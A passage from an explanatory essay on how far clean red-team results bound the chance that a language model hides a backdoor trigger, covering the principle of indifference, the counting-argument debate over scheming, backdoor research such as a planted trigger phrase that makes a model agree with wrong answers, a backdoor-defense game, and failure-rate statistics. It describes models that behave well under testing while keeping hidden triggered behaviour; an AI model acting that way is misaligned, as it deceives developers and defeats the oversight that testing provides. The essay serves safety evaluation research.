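The model and the test results are the same in every row. A developer who wanted to release the model could divide by topic, a critic who wanted to stop the release could divide by string, and both could claim to follow the principle of indifference.

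In the cube example, edge, area and volume all describe the same object, but a trigger that responds to any prompt in Welsh is different from one that responds to any question about cooking. The first row of the table assumes that a trigger covers a whole topic, so one test of the topic would reveal it. A model with the Welsh trigger could pass English tests on all 1,000 topics.

The developer can therefore put all three types of trigger into one calculation. If each type gets a third of the 20 percent prior, the residual probability is 14.6 percent. If topic triggers get 80 percent of the prior and the other two types get 10 percent each, the residual probability is 6.4 percent. This is an improvement because the developer has to state an opinion about what triggers are like. But equal thirds would be indifference again, applied to a list that somebody made up, and adding dates as a fourth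 type would change the answer.

To prevent such contradictions, Keynes proposed applying the principle only to alternatives that don't split into further alternatives of the same form. "The British Isles" fails this test because it splits into two countries. A topic such as cooking also fails, because it splits into baking, frying and so on. An exact string passes, which seems to favour the least reassuring row of the table.

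But Keynes also requires a judgement that the known differences between the alternatives are irrelevant. If someone draws balls from an urn with a magnet, and the black ones are iron and the white ones tin, the two colours are no longer equally likely. Strings also differ in relevant ways. Someone planting a trigger might well prefer a phrase that people can remember, and a trigger that arises by accident presumably involves text that resembles the training data. So even though the strings can't be split, Keynes's rules don't give the developer a numerical probability.

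### Infinitely many strings

The five-token limit was arbitrary, and without a limit on length there are infinitely many strings. No ordinary probability distribution can make them all equally likely, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. If each string had a probability of one in a trillion, two trillion of them would add up to 2, and with any other positive probability, enough strings would also push the total above 1. If each had a probability of 0, the total would be 0.

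That last step relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of separate possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that some versions of probability theory drop this rule. Each string could then have a probability of zero while the whole list had a probability of one. This would not help a red team, because no finite number of tests could lower the residual probability.

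Real models accept only a limited number of tokens, so the list of possible inputs is finite and a uniform distribution over it exists. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 times as many strings of any given length as there are strings one token shorter. Almost all possible inputs are therefore as long as the model allows, and almost all of them are gibberish. A developer who treated all inputs as equally likely to be the trigger would have to be nearly certain that it was a maximum-length string of gibberish.

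The usual remedy is to give longer strings less probability. One way is to model a trigger as written one random token at a time, with a fair coin toss after each token to decide whether to stop. The probabilities then add up to one, and about 97 percent of triggers have five tokens or fewer. If the chance of stopping after each token is 1 percent, only about 5 percent of triggers are that short. Even if testers could check every string of up to five tokens, a clean result would lower a 20 percent prior to 0.8 percent with the fair coin, but only to 19.2 percent with the 1 percent chance of stopping.

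The developer's ignorance gives no reason to favour one stopping rule over the other. Weighting by length is a substantive assumption about what triggers are like. It may be a good assumption, but it needs evidence, and calling it indifference hides that need.

### The dispute over counting arguments

AI researchers have argued about the principle of indifference when discussing scheming, where a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. A scheming model would have hidden unsafe behaviour that a good opportunity would trigger. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a "counting argument" for expecting scheming. The argument is that a great many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, and a schemer with any of them would do well in training, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do equally well. There are therefore "more"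 schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies with a parody. Suppose researchers train a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the examples has more than 400 million digits. Almost all of these functions get almost all the other sums wrong. By the logic of counting, a trained network should fail on sums it hasn't seen, but in practice networks learn to add.

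Networks can also represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training could produce such a network but doesn't. Belrose and Pope conclude that the mistake is to treat training as a random draw from a list, and that the principle of indifference is invalid in general.

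Evan Hubinger, who led the Sleeper Agents study, answered that the parody should have counted programs or settings of a network's weights. Hubinger argued that many more of these produce a simple function than any particular complicated one, so counting them predicts that networks will learn to add. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a simple specification leaves more details free to vary. In Byrnes's example, "the goal is helpfulness" is one item, whereas "the goal is" followed by whatever random word comes next covers a whole dictionary.

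The dispute was partly about the word "indifference". Hubinger's mathematical model starts with an endless string of bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, which a computer reads as a program. Belrose objected that this gives exponentially more probability to shorter programs, so it isn't indifference between programs. Hubinger replied that the indifference is between the two values of each bit, and that the higher probability of short programs follows from it.

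Hubinger is right that fair coin flips are symmetric and that an endless series of them has a well-defined distribution, even though each particular endless sequence has probability zero. But symmetry between bits supports conclusions about programs only once someone has chosen a computer to read the bits, just as the trigger-writing example needed a stopping rule. Belrose's more important objection is that we have no reason to expect neural network training to resemble this process. Hubinger agreed that applying such theory to real systems is "quite fraught" and was happy to turn to experiments instead.

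Carlsmith replied that someone who knew all the philosophical problems with indifference, but nothing about how neural networks behave, shouldn't have been very surprised if networks had failed to generalise. Rejecting a bad argument for a high probability doesn't justify a low one, so Belrose and Pope need separate evidence for putting the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

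One piece of evidence they offer is that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. If the bias is strong, it also makes a trigger that nobody planted more likely to be something broad, like a topic, than one exact string. The bias is weaker evidence about planted triggers, because Sleeper Agents successfully trained a model to respond to an exact string.

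By the end, neither side was relying on counting possibilities alone. Hubinger weights them by a model of training, and Belrose and Pope want to know what training does. Red-teaming conclusions should not rest on counting alone either. It is a counting argument to say that 90 percent of the danger is gone because we tested 90 percent of the topics, or that the tests were worthless because we tested almost none of the possible strings.

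### Starting from how triggers arise

One sensible basis for dividing up the places is the process that puts triggers in them. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed a rule of this kind, which Belrose and Pope discuss but do not accept. Under his rule, when one variable explains another, the principle of indifference applies at most to the explanatory variable, and the probabilities for the other are derived from it. In the cube factory, this would mean finding out what the machine controls. If the workers set the edge length, indifference might apply to edge lengths but not to volumes.

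A trigger might come from an attacker's choice, an accident in the training data or the model's own reasoning. An attacker can pick a random password that no red team will type. Bad training data is more likely to produce a broad trigger, as it did in the model that gave malicious answers about fishing trips. A model that reasons its way to bad behaviour might hold back whenever it suspects a test.

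Suppose the developer divides the 20 percent prior into 5 percentage points for attackers, 12 for training data and 3 for the model's own reasoning. Suppose also that the campaign would find 90 percent of the triggers that come from training data and none of the others. After a clean result, the probability of a trigger is 10.3 percent. Attackers now account for more than half of that probability, up from a quarter before the campaign. The developer might therefore learn more from checking who had access to the training data than from running more tests of the same type.

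However, these figures are as invented as the original 20 percent. A different split, with 1 point for attackers, 18 for training data and 1 for the model's own reasoning, would make the residual probability 4.5 percent. The principle of indifference can't settle the split by giving each origin a third, because "attackers" could be divided into employees and outsiders, and Keynes's problem would return. Splitting the figure by origin still gives the developer a set of questions that evidence can help to answer.

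### Ranges of probability

Another option is not to require a single number. Keynes denied that every probability has a numerical value, and Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil with Indifference?*, argues that being able to treat something as a known risk is an achievement, which traditional indifference principles trivialise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a long-standing alternative in which a person's state of belief need not be a single precise probability, and one common version uses a set of distributions. The developer could keep all three rows of the earlier table and report a residual probability between 2.4 and 20 percent.

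This is more honest than picking one row, but it makes decisions harder. If the developer releases a model only when the residual probability is below 5 percent, it can't tell from a range of 2.4 to 20 percent whether to release this one. If it acted on the highest figure in the range, no number of tests on new topics would be enough, because the five-token strings would keep that figure at almost 20 percent.

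A wide enough range can also make learning impossible. Suppose the developer won't rule out any prior between 0 and 100 percent. After 900 clean topics, the range still runs from 0 to 100 percent, because for any residual probability, however high, some prior leads to it. Vallinder examines this problem in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. Bradley calls it a major alleged problem for imprecise probabilities, but argues that some forms of them still do better than ordinary probabilities when judged on coherence, learning and insensitivity to how a problem is presented. A developer can avoid the problem by accepting limits on the prior, though those limits also need a justification. For example, a range of 1 to 50 percent would narrow to between 0.1 and 9.1 percent if triggers cover whole topics.

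Some philosophers reject ranges altogether. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga argues for a single number even when there is no obvious symmetry for the principle of indifference to use. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and it is natural to give a range for the probability that the next object is toothpaste. Elga objects that someone with a range may turn down two bets offered one after the other even though accepting both would guarantee a profit. Chandler replies that at least one type of imprecise probability satisfies a slightly weaker version of the principle behind Elga's argument.

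### Symmetries that people create

The last option is to use equal probabilities only where there is a real symmetry. Norton observes in *Problems for Probability* that the sides of a die are equally likely because people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. Belrose and Pope make the same point about coins, and conclude that such examples are no evidence for a general rule about ignorance.

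Triggers sometimes have a symmetry like this. If an attacker used a random number generator to choose a password of a known length, every password of that length is equally likely, but testing is hopeless in that case.

Testers can create a more useful symmetry by choosing topics at random. If they draw 900 of the 1,000 by lottery, each topic has a 90 percent chance of being tested. Before the draw, the campaign therefore has a one in ten chance of missing a trigger that covers a single topic, even if some topics are much more likely than others to contain a trigger. This result doesn't depend on premise 2. An attacker who doesn't know which topics were drawn can't reduce the chance of being tested by choosing an obscure one.

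A lottery over topics helps only with the choice of topics, so it does nothing to find a trigger in an untested language. It can also leave out a topic that the developer has reason to test. Suppose the developer thinks that online banking accounts for half the probability of a trigger, and the lottery leaves banking out. The residual probability after 900 clean topics is then about 12 percent instead of 2.4 percent. If the team tests banking on purpose and draws the other 899 topics at random, a clean result lowers the residual probability to 1.2 percent.

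## Whether clean tests in some places say anything about the others

Under the redistribution argument, finding 900 topics clean makes the next topic slightly more likely to contain a trigger, whereas most testers would become more confident that it is clean. The increase follows from premise 1, that the model has at most one trigger, and from the part of premise 4 that makes places uninformative about each other. If a developer replaces these assumptions, the probability of a trigger in the next topic can stay the same or fall sharply, and the developer can still claim to be applying the principle of indifference.

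### Three kinds of indifference

Suppose there are only four places. Testers check two of them with a perfectly reliable test and find both clean. Before the tests, the developer could have been indifferent in at least three ways.

The redistribution argument uses the single-trigger prior. The developer gives "no trigger" a probability of 1/2 and divides the other 1/2 equally among the four places, so each gets 1/8. The two clean tests rule out 2/8, which leaves 3/4. The probability for the next place becomes 1/8 divided by 3/4, or 1/6, and the residual probability becomes 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3.

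Under the pattern prior, any number of places can be unsafe. Four places that are each safe or unsafe make 16 patterns, and the developer treats all 16 as equally likely. Only one is entirely safe, so the residual probability starts at 15/16. Four patterns remain possible after the two clean tests, because each of the two untested places may still be safe or unsafe. Three of these four include an unsafe place, so the residual probability falls to 3/4. The next place to be tested is unsafe in two of the four, so the probability that it is unsafe is still 1/2.

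Under the count prior, the developer is indifferent about how many places are unsafe. It gives each number from zero to four a probability of 1/5, then divides that equally among the patterns with that many unsafe places. The entirely safe pattern gets 1/5, each of the four patterns with one unsafe place gets 1/20, and each of the six with two gets 1/30. The same four patterns survive the tests as before, but their weights are now 12/60 for the safe one, 3/60 for each pattern with one unsafe place, and 2/60 for the pattern with two, for a total of 20/60. The next place is unsafe in patterns with a total weight of 5/60, so its probability of being unsafe is 5/20, or 1/4. The residual probability is 8/20, or 2/5.

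| Prior | Next place, before | Next place, after | Residual, before | Residual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-trigger | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Pattern | 1/2 | 1/2 | 15/16 | 3/4 |
| Count | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4/5 | 2/5 |

The residual probability falls in every row, because a safe model always passes and an unsafe one may not. The next-place probability rises, stays the same or falls, depending on which possibilities the developer treated as equally likely.

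The rows start from different residual probabilities, so the drops are hard to compare. With 1,000 places, the count prior gives a residual probability of 99.9 percent before testing and 10 percent after 900 clean tests. A developer who also starts at 99.9 percent but assumes a single trigger should still be 99 percent sure that the model is unsafe after the same 900 clean tests.

### Laplace's rule and Carnap's two measures

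The count prior leads to Laplace's rule of succession. If *u* of the first *r* places were unsafe, the probability that the next one is unsafe is

(u + 1)/(r + 2)

This gives 1/4 after two clean places, as in the table, and 1/902 after 900. The total number of places does not affect the result.

The usual derivation of Laplace's rule supposes that an event has some unknown chance of happening, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* explains that Keynes saw a contradiction here, because the derivation starts with an unknown probability and yet gives a definite probability of 1/2 before any observations. But in red-team testing, the unknown probability is the share of places that are unsafe, and the definite one is the probability that a particular place is unsafe. A developer can be unsure of the share and still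 average over its possible values to get a probability for one place.

Rudolf Carnap compared the pattern prior with the count prior in *On Inductive Logic* (1945). His "state-descriptions" specify which individuals have a property, like the patterns above, while his "structure-descriptions" specify only how many have it. If all state-descriptions are equally probable, the probability that the next individual has the property stays at 1/2 whatever the earlier ones were like, as in the example of the green birds. Carnap admitted that this measure looks plausible, but wrote that to adopt it would be "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

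Carnap therefore preferred to give structure-descriptions equal probabilities, which does permit learning. But he did not think that indifference justified this choice, since structure-descriptions plainly differ. In the four-place example, "two unsafe places" covers six patterns and "no unsafe places" covers one. He thought that only the measure's consequences could justify it.

The count prior also depends on how the developer describes a place, much as the single-trigger prior depends on how the developer divides up the inputs. Suppose the developer records whether the model leaks private data in each place and whether it writes malware there. There are then four kinds of place, and only one is safe. After *r* clean places, Carnap's measure gives a probability of 3/(r + 4) that the next one is unsafe. After two clean places this is 1/2, double the 1/4 from Laplace's rule. After 900 it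 is 3/904, or about 0.3 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent from Laplace's rule. The ratio is larger after 900, but both probabilities are small, so the choice of description matters less for most decisions.

Carnap later described a whole range of methods, which differ in how quickly someone learns. When a place can only be safe or unsafe, the probability that the next one is unsafe after *r* clean places is

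(λ/2)/(r + λ)

where λ (lambda) is zero or any positive number. Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Setting it to 0 makes the developer certain of the next place after a single clean test, which is absurdly fast. At 1,000, the probability is still 26 percent after 900 clean places, and as λ grows without limit, the probability stays at 1/2 whatever the testers find. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap regarded the choice of λ as a practical one and compared changing it to changing a saw or a car. For a red team, though, a suitable λ depends on how similar the places are to each other, and that is a fact about the model.

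### Hume and the no-free-lunch theorems

David Hume raised the underlying problem in the 18th century. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* illustrates it with bread. If the bread someone has eaten so far has been nourishing, they seem justified in expecting the next similar piece to be nourishing too. Hume argued that such inferences assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and past success can't establish that assumption without relying on it. Likewise, 900 clean topics support a prediction about the next one only if topics tend to resemble each other.

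Some philosophers have hoped that the principle of indifference could justify inferences from tested cases to untested ones. In 2015, Roger White argued that far more of the possible sequences of events suit inductive reasoning than don't. Barnett and Li, in *Fool Me Once*, reply that in the cases White focuses on, induction is no more accurate than random guessing if we assume indifference. Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, reaches the same conclusion using a result from machine learning.

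The four places illustrate the theorem. Suppose one tester predicts that each place will match the majority of the earlier results, and guesses "safe" when there is no majority. A second tester, the contrarian, always predicts the opposite of the first. The majority tester gets all four places right if they are all safe, and the contrarian does if the pattern is unsafe, safe, unsafe, safe. Over all 16 possible patterns, each tester gets four places right once, three right four times, two right six times, one right four times and none right once. Any other method of making yes-or-no predictions has the same record, because for a given method, each possible list of hits and misses comes from exactly one pattern. If all patterns are equally likely, no method can be expected to beat another.

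*The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (David Wolpert, 2021) denies that these theorems are a reason to adopt the pattern prior. Wolpert, who published the original theorems in 1996, points out that a similar result holds for an average over all possible priors, so a method that does better than another under some priors must do correspondingly worse under the others. To escape the problem, a developer therefore has to identify how real models differ from random patterns, not just observe that they do.

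The pattern prior is a very confident opinion, though it may look like an admission of ignorance. Someone who applies it to 1,000 places is more than 99 percent sure that between 450 and 550 of them are unsafe. If 900 of them then test clean, that person should probably question the prior. Schurz makes a similar point about infinite sequences, for which the pattern prior amounts to certainty that the world is completely irregular.

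But this doesn't make the count prior correct. Schurz concludes that neither prior is objectively more natural, because every prior is biased in some way. He does favour equal probabilities for frequencies in a book that Wolpert criticises. Wolpert objects that statistical physics, which thousands of experiments support, relies on equal probabilities for patterns. Those experiments are good evidence about magnets and gases, but they give little reason to think that a model's safety on one topic is independent of its safety on another.

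In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue that the theorems presuppose learning from data alone, whereas many standard learning algorithms also need a statistical model, a set of assumptions that someone supplies for each application. On their view, an algorithm can still be good relative to those assumptions, despite the theorems. For a red team, the relevant assumptions concern how unsafe behaviour spreads from one place to another.

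### Widespread flaws and isolated triggers

An ordinary flaw usually has a cause that affects many inputs. If training rewarded a model for telling users what they want to hear, for example, the model will probably flatter them about their cooking as well as their code. Networks also tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which Belrose and Pope used as an argument against scheming, so a flaw that appears on one input is likely to appear on similar ones. For flaws like these, clean tests in some places should make a developer less worried about the others, as they do under the count prior.

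A deliberately planted trigger can be much more isolated. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models that answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoned training, adding the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with the user's wrong answer almost every time. Without the phrase, its accuracy stays at about 88 percent, so a tester who left the phrase out could ask about every capital in the world and learn nothing about the trigger.

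Letting such a model write freely may not help much either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, researchers collected 512 unprompted outputs from a model whose trigger involved an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one output was related to the trigger, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book that would not have set off the behaviour.

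However, harmful triggers can also worsen a model's behaviour in other situations. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings of this as one reason for studying a harmless trigger instead, a Latin phrase that makes a model switch from English to French. If a harmful trigger would have these wider effects, clean tests in other situations are some evidence that the model doesn't have it.

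Premise 1 is also false of some models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained models to have eight triggers each, with effects such as switching the output to German or putting it in capitals. *Patronus* (2025) reports that a search of several models with planted triggers also found unintended ones, possibly because planting several triggers at once had created similar combinations.

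Assuming a single trigger is usually the cautious choice, because more triggers give the testers more chances to find one. Suppose the developer gives a 20 percent probability to the model having triggers, and the testers find 900 of 1,000 places clean. If a model with triggers would have only one, the probability that this model has a trigger falls to 2.4 percent. If it would have two, in different places chosen at random, the probability falls to about 0.25 percent, because both would have to be among the 100 untested places. But this depends on the triggers being scattered. All eight triggers in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* were sequences of three random words, so a red team that worked through topics with ordinary prompts could easily miss every one.

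A developer who is unsure which kind of problem to expect can include both in the prior. Suppose 15 of the 20 percentage points go to a widespread flaw, which is equally likely to affect any number of places from 1 to 1,000, and 5 go to a single isolated trigger. The widespread flaw has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of leaving the first 900 places clean, while the isolated trigger has a 1 in 10 chance. After 900 clean places, the residual probability is about 0.6 percent, and the isolated trigger accounts for more than 99 percent of it.

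The probability that the next topic shows unsafe behaviour falls from 7.5 percent to about 0.006 percent, so the testers are right to worry less about it. But they have now practically ruled out a widespread flaw, and each further clean topic slightly raises the probability for the next one, as in the redistribution argument. The split between 15 and 5 points is invented, but other splits would generally shift the worry in the same direction. After a long run of clean tests, an isolated trigger is the main remaining worry, unless the developer was almost certain at the start that there wasn't one.

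### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study isolated triggers as a game. The players deal with functions that answer yes or no to each input, and every function must come from an agreed class. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
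2. Chance selects one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function, which must give a different answer on the trigger but can differ from the original on at most a small share of inputs, ε (epsilon).
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger. The defender has to work out which.

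The defender can read the full description of the function and see its answers on further random inputs. A class of functions is defendable, for a given ε, if some method wins with high probability against every attacker. The defender has an easier job than a red team because it only has to judge one input at a time rather than find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because earlier work had shown that some triggers are undetectable to a defender who has the model but no suspicious input.

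The game would be unfair if the attacker could choose the original function after learning the trigger. Suppose each function in the class answers yes to exactly one input. The attacker could choose an original that answers yes to the trigger, and an altered function that answers yes to some other random input. In either case the defender would almost always see a function that answers yes to one random input, along with a different input, so no method could do better than guessing.

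If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. If a class could produce all 16 patterns on the four places, but not all 32 patterns on any five, its VC dimension would be 4.

The attacker's best approach is closely related to the pattern prior. The attacker takes a set of inputs on which every combination of answers is possible and picks one combination at random. Changing the answer on the trigger gives another combination that was just as likely, so the answers on the other inputs give the defender no clue about whether it was changed. Similarly, when all patterns are equally likely, clean results in some places are no evidence about the next.

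The defender does better when the class of functions is too limited for every answer to vary independently. The defender takes a small random sample of the function's answers, uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this many times with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger. Small samples matter because they usually miss the few inputs on which the attacker changed the answer.

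For a class with VC dimension *d*, Christiano and colleagues prove that this method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and changes to at most one input in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5 percent of the time. If the attacker can instead change one input in 1,000, no method is guaranteed to do much better than a coin toss. A rarer trigger is harder for a red team to find but easier for this defender to recognise, because a function with a very rare exception stands out more from the rest of its class.

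This result gives only limited assurance about large language models. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, and large models have billions, so the guarantee would apply only to extremely rare triggers. The functions that training is likely to produce may form a much more limited class, but the theorem doesn't show this.

The guarantee also sets no limit on computing time, and the general method takes exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues show that if an algorithm can efficiently learn a class from examples, a defender can efficiently protect it. A defender can also efficiently protect some classes that no algorithm can efficiently learn. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, functions in rich enough classes can have triggers that no efficient test can find.

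Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a trigger of that kind, though a trained network might still be hard to interpret in a looser sense. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also distinguishes these triggers from those attackers plant through training data. A developer with the training data and a record of the training process may have enough information to recognise a trigger hidden in the finished model.

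One of the defences, which applies to decision trees, uses only the input being checked and no others. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. For most uniformly random inputs, the series is fairly short. An alteration that affects very few inputs must be at the end of a long series of questions, in either the original tree or the altered one. The original is unlikely to need so many questions for a randomly chosen trigger, so the defender can count the questions and reject an input that needs too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the function reached its answer.

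The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that concern about scheming partly motivated the game. But a scheming model's trigger would arise from the model's design and training data rather than at random, and a defence that learns from the model's other answers might reproduce the same problem. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of a model that works out whether it is still in training. But they have few examples of such defences so far, and a decision tree is far simpler than a language model.

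## How many clean tests bound a failure rate

The calculations so far depend on how the developer divides the inputs into places. A developer can avoid that choice by drawing test prompts at random from some distribution and estimating the model's failure rate on it. This method assumes that every prompt is an independent draw with the same chance of failure, which is often untrue of real tests.

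### The rule of three

If the failure rate is p, each prompt has a probability of 1 − p of passing, and the probability that n independent prompts all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 will pass a 520-prompt test 59 percent of the time, while a model that fails on one in 100 will pass only about 0.5 percent of the time.

To put an upper limit on the failure rate, the developer looks for the rate at which a clean result would have become improbable, which by convention means a probability of 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

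p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 900 clean prompts, the limit is about one failure in 300. For 520 prompts, the exact formula gives 0.57 percent, or one in 174. The approximation is close even for small samples. For 20 trials it gives 15 percent, and the exact answer is 14 percent (Eypasch, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*).

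Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major injury to a blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations. The highest limit came from a series with too few operations to rule out a high rate, and its surgeons weren't necessarily more dangerous than the others.

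The number 3 comes from the choice of 5 percent. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use a two-sided interval with 99 percent confidence, which allows 0.5 percent for error at each end and raises the bound from 3/n to about 5.3/n. They apply it to repeated answers to a single prompt. A clean result at one temperature (a setting for how randomly the model chooses words) doesn't limit the failure rate at another. In their example, the model gave no harmful answers at 0.7 but four at 1.0.

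Random sampling can't show that a rare failure is possible until it produces one. Nazeri and colleagues therefore steer the model towards harmful answers and add up the probabilities the unsteered model gives to the ones they find. The total is a guaranteed lower limit on the true failure rate. If the search finds no harmful answers, the limit is zero, which isn't evidence that the model is safe.

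### A low failure rate and a safe model

A developer with 520 clean prompts can be "95 percent confident" that the failure rate is at most 0.57 percent. This means the method sets the limit too low in no more than 5 percent of the test series it is used on. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that this model's failure rate is below the limit, or that the model is safe, because those probabilities also depend on a prior.

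Suppose, as before, that the developer starts with a 20 percent probability that the model has hidden unsafe behaviour, and that a model without it never fails. The probability that remains after 520 clean prompts depends on how often the behaviour would show up if it existed.

| Failure rate if the behaviour exists | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Residual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
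| 0.1% | 59% | 12.9% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 19.2% |

The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57 percent in every row. Even if this limit is valid, the developer may remain almost as worried about a hidden trigger as before the tests.

A developer who doesn't know the failure rate might treat all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This leads to Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of 1/902 that the next prompt fails after 900 clean ones. But statisticians have several standard priors for expressing ignorance about a rate, and they disagree badly when no failures have been observed, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows. The Jeffreys prior, which favours rates near 0 and 1, gives about half of Laplace's figure. Another common prior gives zero. All of these priors are symmetric, so they put as much probability on failure rates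 above 50 percent as on rates below it, which hardly anyone would believe about a model that a developer was considering for release.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using what is already known. In their main example, an old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the new agent, 12 times the old agent's known rate. If a doctor initially expects the two agents to be about equally risky, and is 95 percent sure that the new one is at most five times as risky, the results from the 167 patients lower the expected rate to 0.022 percent and the 95 percent limit to 0.11 percent. Most of the difference from the rule of three comes from the doctor's prior, so the result depends on how well that prior is justified.

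Using the upper limit as the failure rate can lead people to underestimate a danger, even though it may seem cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.023 percent for the false-positive rate. Using that limit as the rate gives a 1.8 percent probability that the baby had the disorder, whereas using the average rate, given the data and a prior based on expert advice, gives 5.3 percent. The first figure is lower because the limit exaggerates the risk of a false alarm. A developer could make the same mistake with a monitor that has never raised a false alarm, and take its first alarm too lightly.

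### How much a clean benchmark shifts the odds

The table above compared an unsafe model with one that never fails. Kaur sets a harder task, which is to tell a model with an unacceptable failure rate p from one with half that rate. (Safety reports most often claim a 50 percent improvement, according to Kaur.) The likelihood ratio of n clean prompts is then

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ

For small p, this is close to e^(−np/2). With 520 prompts and a failure rate of 0.1 percent, it is 0.77. That would lower a 20 percent probability that the model is unacceptable to 16 percent. To divide the odds by k, the developer needs about 2 ln(k)/p clean prompts, so a failure rate one-tenth as high requires ten times as many. Kaur's exact figures are below.

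| Result the developer wants | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Unacceptable model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The numbers in the first three rows depend heavily on the comparison with a model that fails half as often. If the alternative is a model that never fails, a tenfold shift takes only 230 prompts at a failure rate of 1 percent and 23,025 at 0.01 percent. That is usually the better comparison for a hidden trigger, because the trigger is either present or absent.

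Kaur uses this arithmetic to find a failure rate below which no affordable benchmark is informative. If a developer can afford at most 100,000 independent prompts and wants a clean result to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 failures per 100,000. Below that rate, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. A clean result still has some value when the failure rate is just below the boundary, and a developer who could afford a million prompts would lower the boundary tenfold. Stricter scoring can also help, because counting borderline answers as failures raises the failure rate being measured, possibly above the boundary. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

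How far the odds need to fall depends on the prior and on the cost of a mistake. Suppose releasing an unacceptable model is c times as costly as delaying an acceptable one. The expected cost of releasing is lower when the posterior odds that the model is unacceptable are below 1/c. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the developer should release only if

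likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(c × prior odds)

With even prior odds and c equal to 100, the ratio must be 0.01 or lower, which takes 915 clean prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1 percent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent. A developer who starts with a prior of 20 percent has prior odds of 1 to 4 and can stop at a ratio of 0.04, which takes 639 clean prompts for the 1 percent rate and 64,373 for the 0.01 percent rate. A developer who wants to run fewer tests must therefore defend either a lower prior or a lower cost of failure.

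### One failure in 520 prompts

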